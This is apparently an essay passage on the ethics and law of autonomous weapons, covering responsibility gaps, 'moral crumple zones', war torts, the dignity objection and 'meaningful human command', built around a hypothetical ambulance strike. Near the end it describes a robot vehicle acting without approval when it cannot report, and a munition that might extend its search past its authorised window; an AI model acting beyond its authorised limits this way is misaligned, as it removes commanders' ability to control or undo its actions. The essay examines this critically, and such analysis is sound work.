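Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Matthias raised the problem for learning machines in 2004, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons in 2007. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how such a gap could arise in court. Commanders, operators, manufacturers, programmers and weapon reviewers can each point to their limited part in the decision and to the machine's unpredictable behaviour. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a prosecutor might be unable to prove any of the three against anyone involved.

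Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions to build, approve and launch the weapon always leads to the attack. Kozlovski separates three meanings of responsibility, which suggests that each side is partly right. *Accountability* means deserving blame or punishment. *Answerability* means being in a position to explain or justify what happened. *Attributability* means that the action reflects someone's own values.

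The captain is answerable for the attack on the ambulance, because she ordered the mission and can be required to explain it. Whether she deserves punishment depends on what she knew or should have known about the classifier. The attack does not reflect her values, since she never wanted to hit an ambulance. Investigators can therefore question the people who made the decisions, but none of them is necessarily to blame.

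Accidents for which nobody was to blame happened in war long before machine learning. The new danger is that an army can cause them through how it organises its work, if the people who know a model's limits never speak to the people who use it. Armies can largely prevent this by requiring someone to sign for both the evidence and the launch.

A stop button can make the problem worse, because its operator can be blamed for an outcome they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The tactical director in the second Patriot shootdown may have been one, and the operator in the ambulance case, who had 12 seconds and a misleading label, could be another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that legal blame without real control is unfair and hard to enforce in a tribunal.

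The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts" that would make states liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual committed a crime. The ambulance driver's family could then receive compensation and an official finding, but the law would not give them a person to hold accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard personal accountability as one of the purposes of human control.

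### The dignity objection

Some critics would object to the weapon even if it never hit a protected target such as an ambulance. They argue that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, including that of enemy soldiers. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of the argument, the victims lose any chance to appeal to the humanity they share with the people on the other side.

Older weapons are a problem for the dignity argument, because people killed by an artillery shell or a bomb dropped through cloud also have no chance to appeal to anyone. Critics can answer that a gunner decided to fire at those people or that place, whereas the munition found the ambulance by itself. But it is hard to see why a man killed by mistake keeps more of his dignity if the mistake was a pilot's rather than a classifier's.

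Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, focus on the attacker rather than the victim. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, so soldiers can show mercy that no rule demands. An autonomous weapon systematically uses force to the full extent the law allows, so it removes this freedom even if it obeys every rule better than people do. Arkin and Hua cannot answer this objection by showing a lower error rate.

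Robert Graves describes such a moment in *Goodbye to All That*, his memoir of the First World War. Through his rifle sight he saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. The story partly supports Shany and Shereshevsky, because Graves had a choice that a munition would never have had. But it also shows that this freedom may do little to protect the target.

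A commander can show some mercy in advance, for example by allowing the munition to attack trucks but not people on foot. But she cannot foresee that a driver will stop to bandage a wounded civilian. His truck may still be a lawful target, but an operator with a veto could decide to let him go. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore give a reason for a live switch even when the classifier makes no mistakes. That reason is strong for attacks on people and crewed vehicles but very weak for attacks on incoming missiles.

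### Command instead of control

Devitt would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", as would Hepworth and colleagues. Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, treats control narrowly, as carrying out orders. Command involves responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability. A general commands thousands of soldiers without controlling each shot and is still responsible for what they do.

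Devitt's version is close to the American view that people can do most of their thinking before launch. She borrows from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive that tells doctors how to treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. A commander would similarly prepare an "advance control directive" after working with the weapon in training, trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down very fast systems in the simulator and speed up very slow ones so people could examine each decision at a human pace.

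This could have closed the gap between the engineer and the captain. Simulations with ambulances would have exposed the missing pictures, and a written directive would have shown investigators what the captain knew. But the medical comparison leaves out the doctor, who reads the patient's instructions and works out how they apply to an illness the patient did not foresee. With the weapon in the air, nobody would have interpreted a directive that said "never attack an ambulance", and the classifier would still have identified the ambulance as a truck. Devitt acknowledges that whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough is an open question.

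Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version, which extends mission command to machines, with an imaginary robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle tries to report this but has no signal, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

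That behaviour is sensible for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient, but it would be dangerous in the captain's munition. A weapon that followed the same logic could extend its one-hour search when the link failed because the captain wanted the trucks destroyed, and she could not undo the result by disapproving later. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines. A commander can trust a lieutenant to recognise when an order no longer makes sense, but the munition cannot take account of a red cross unless somebody trained it to find one.
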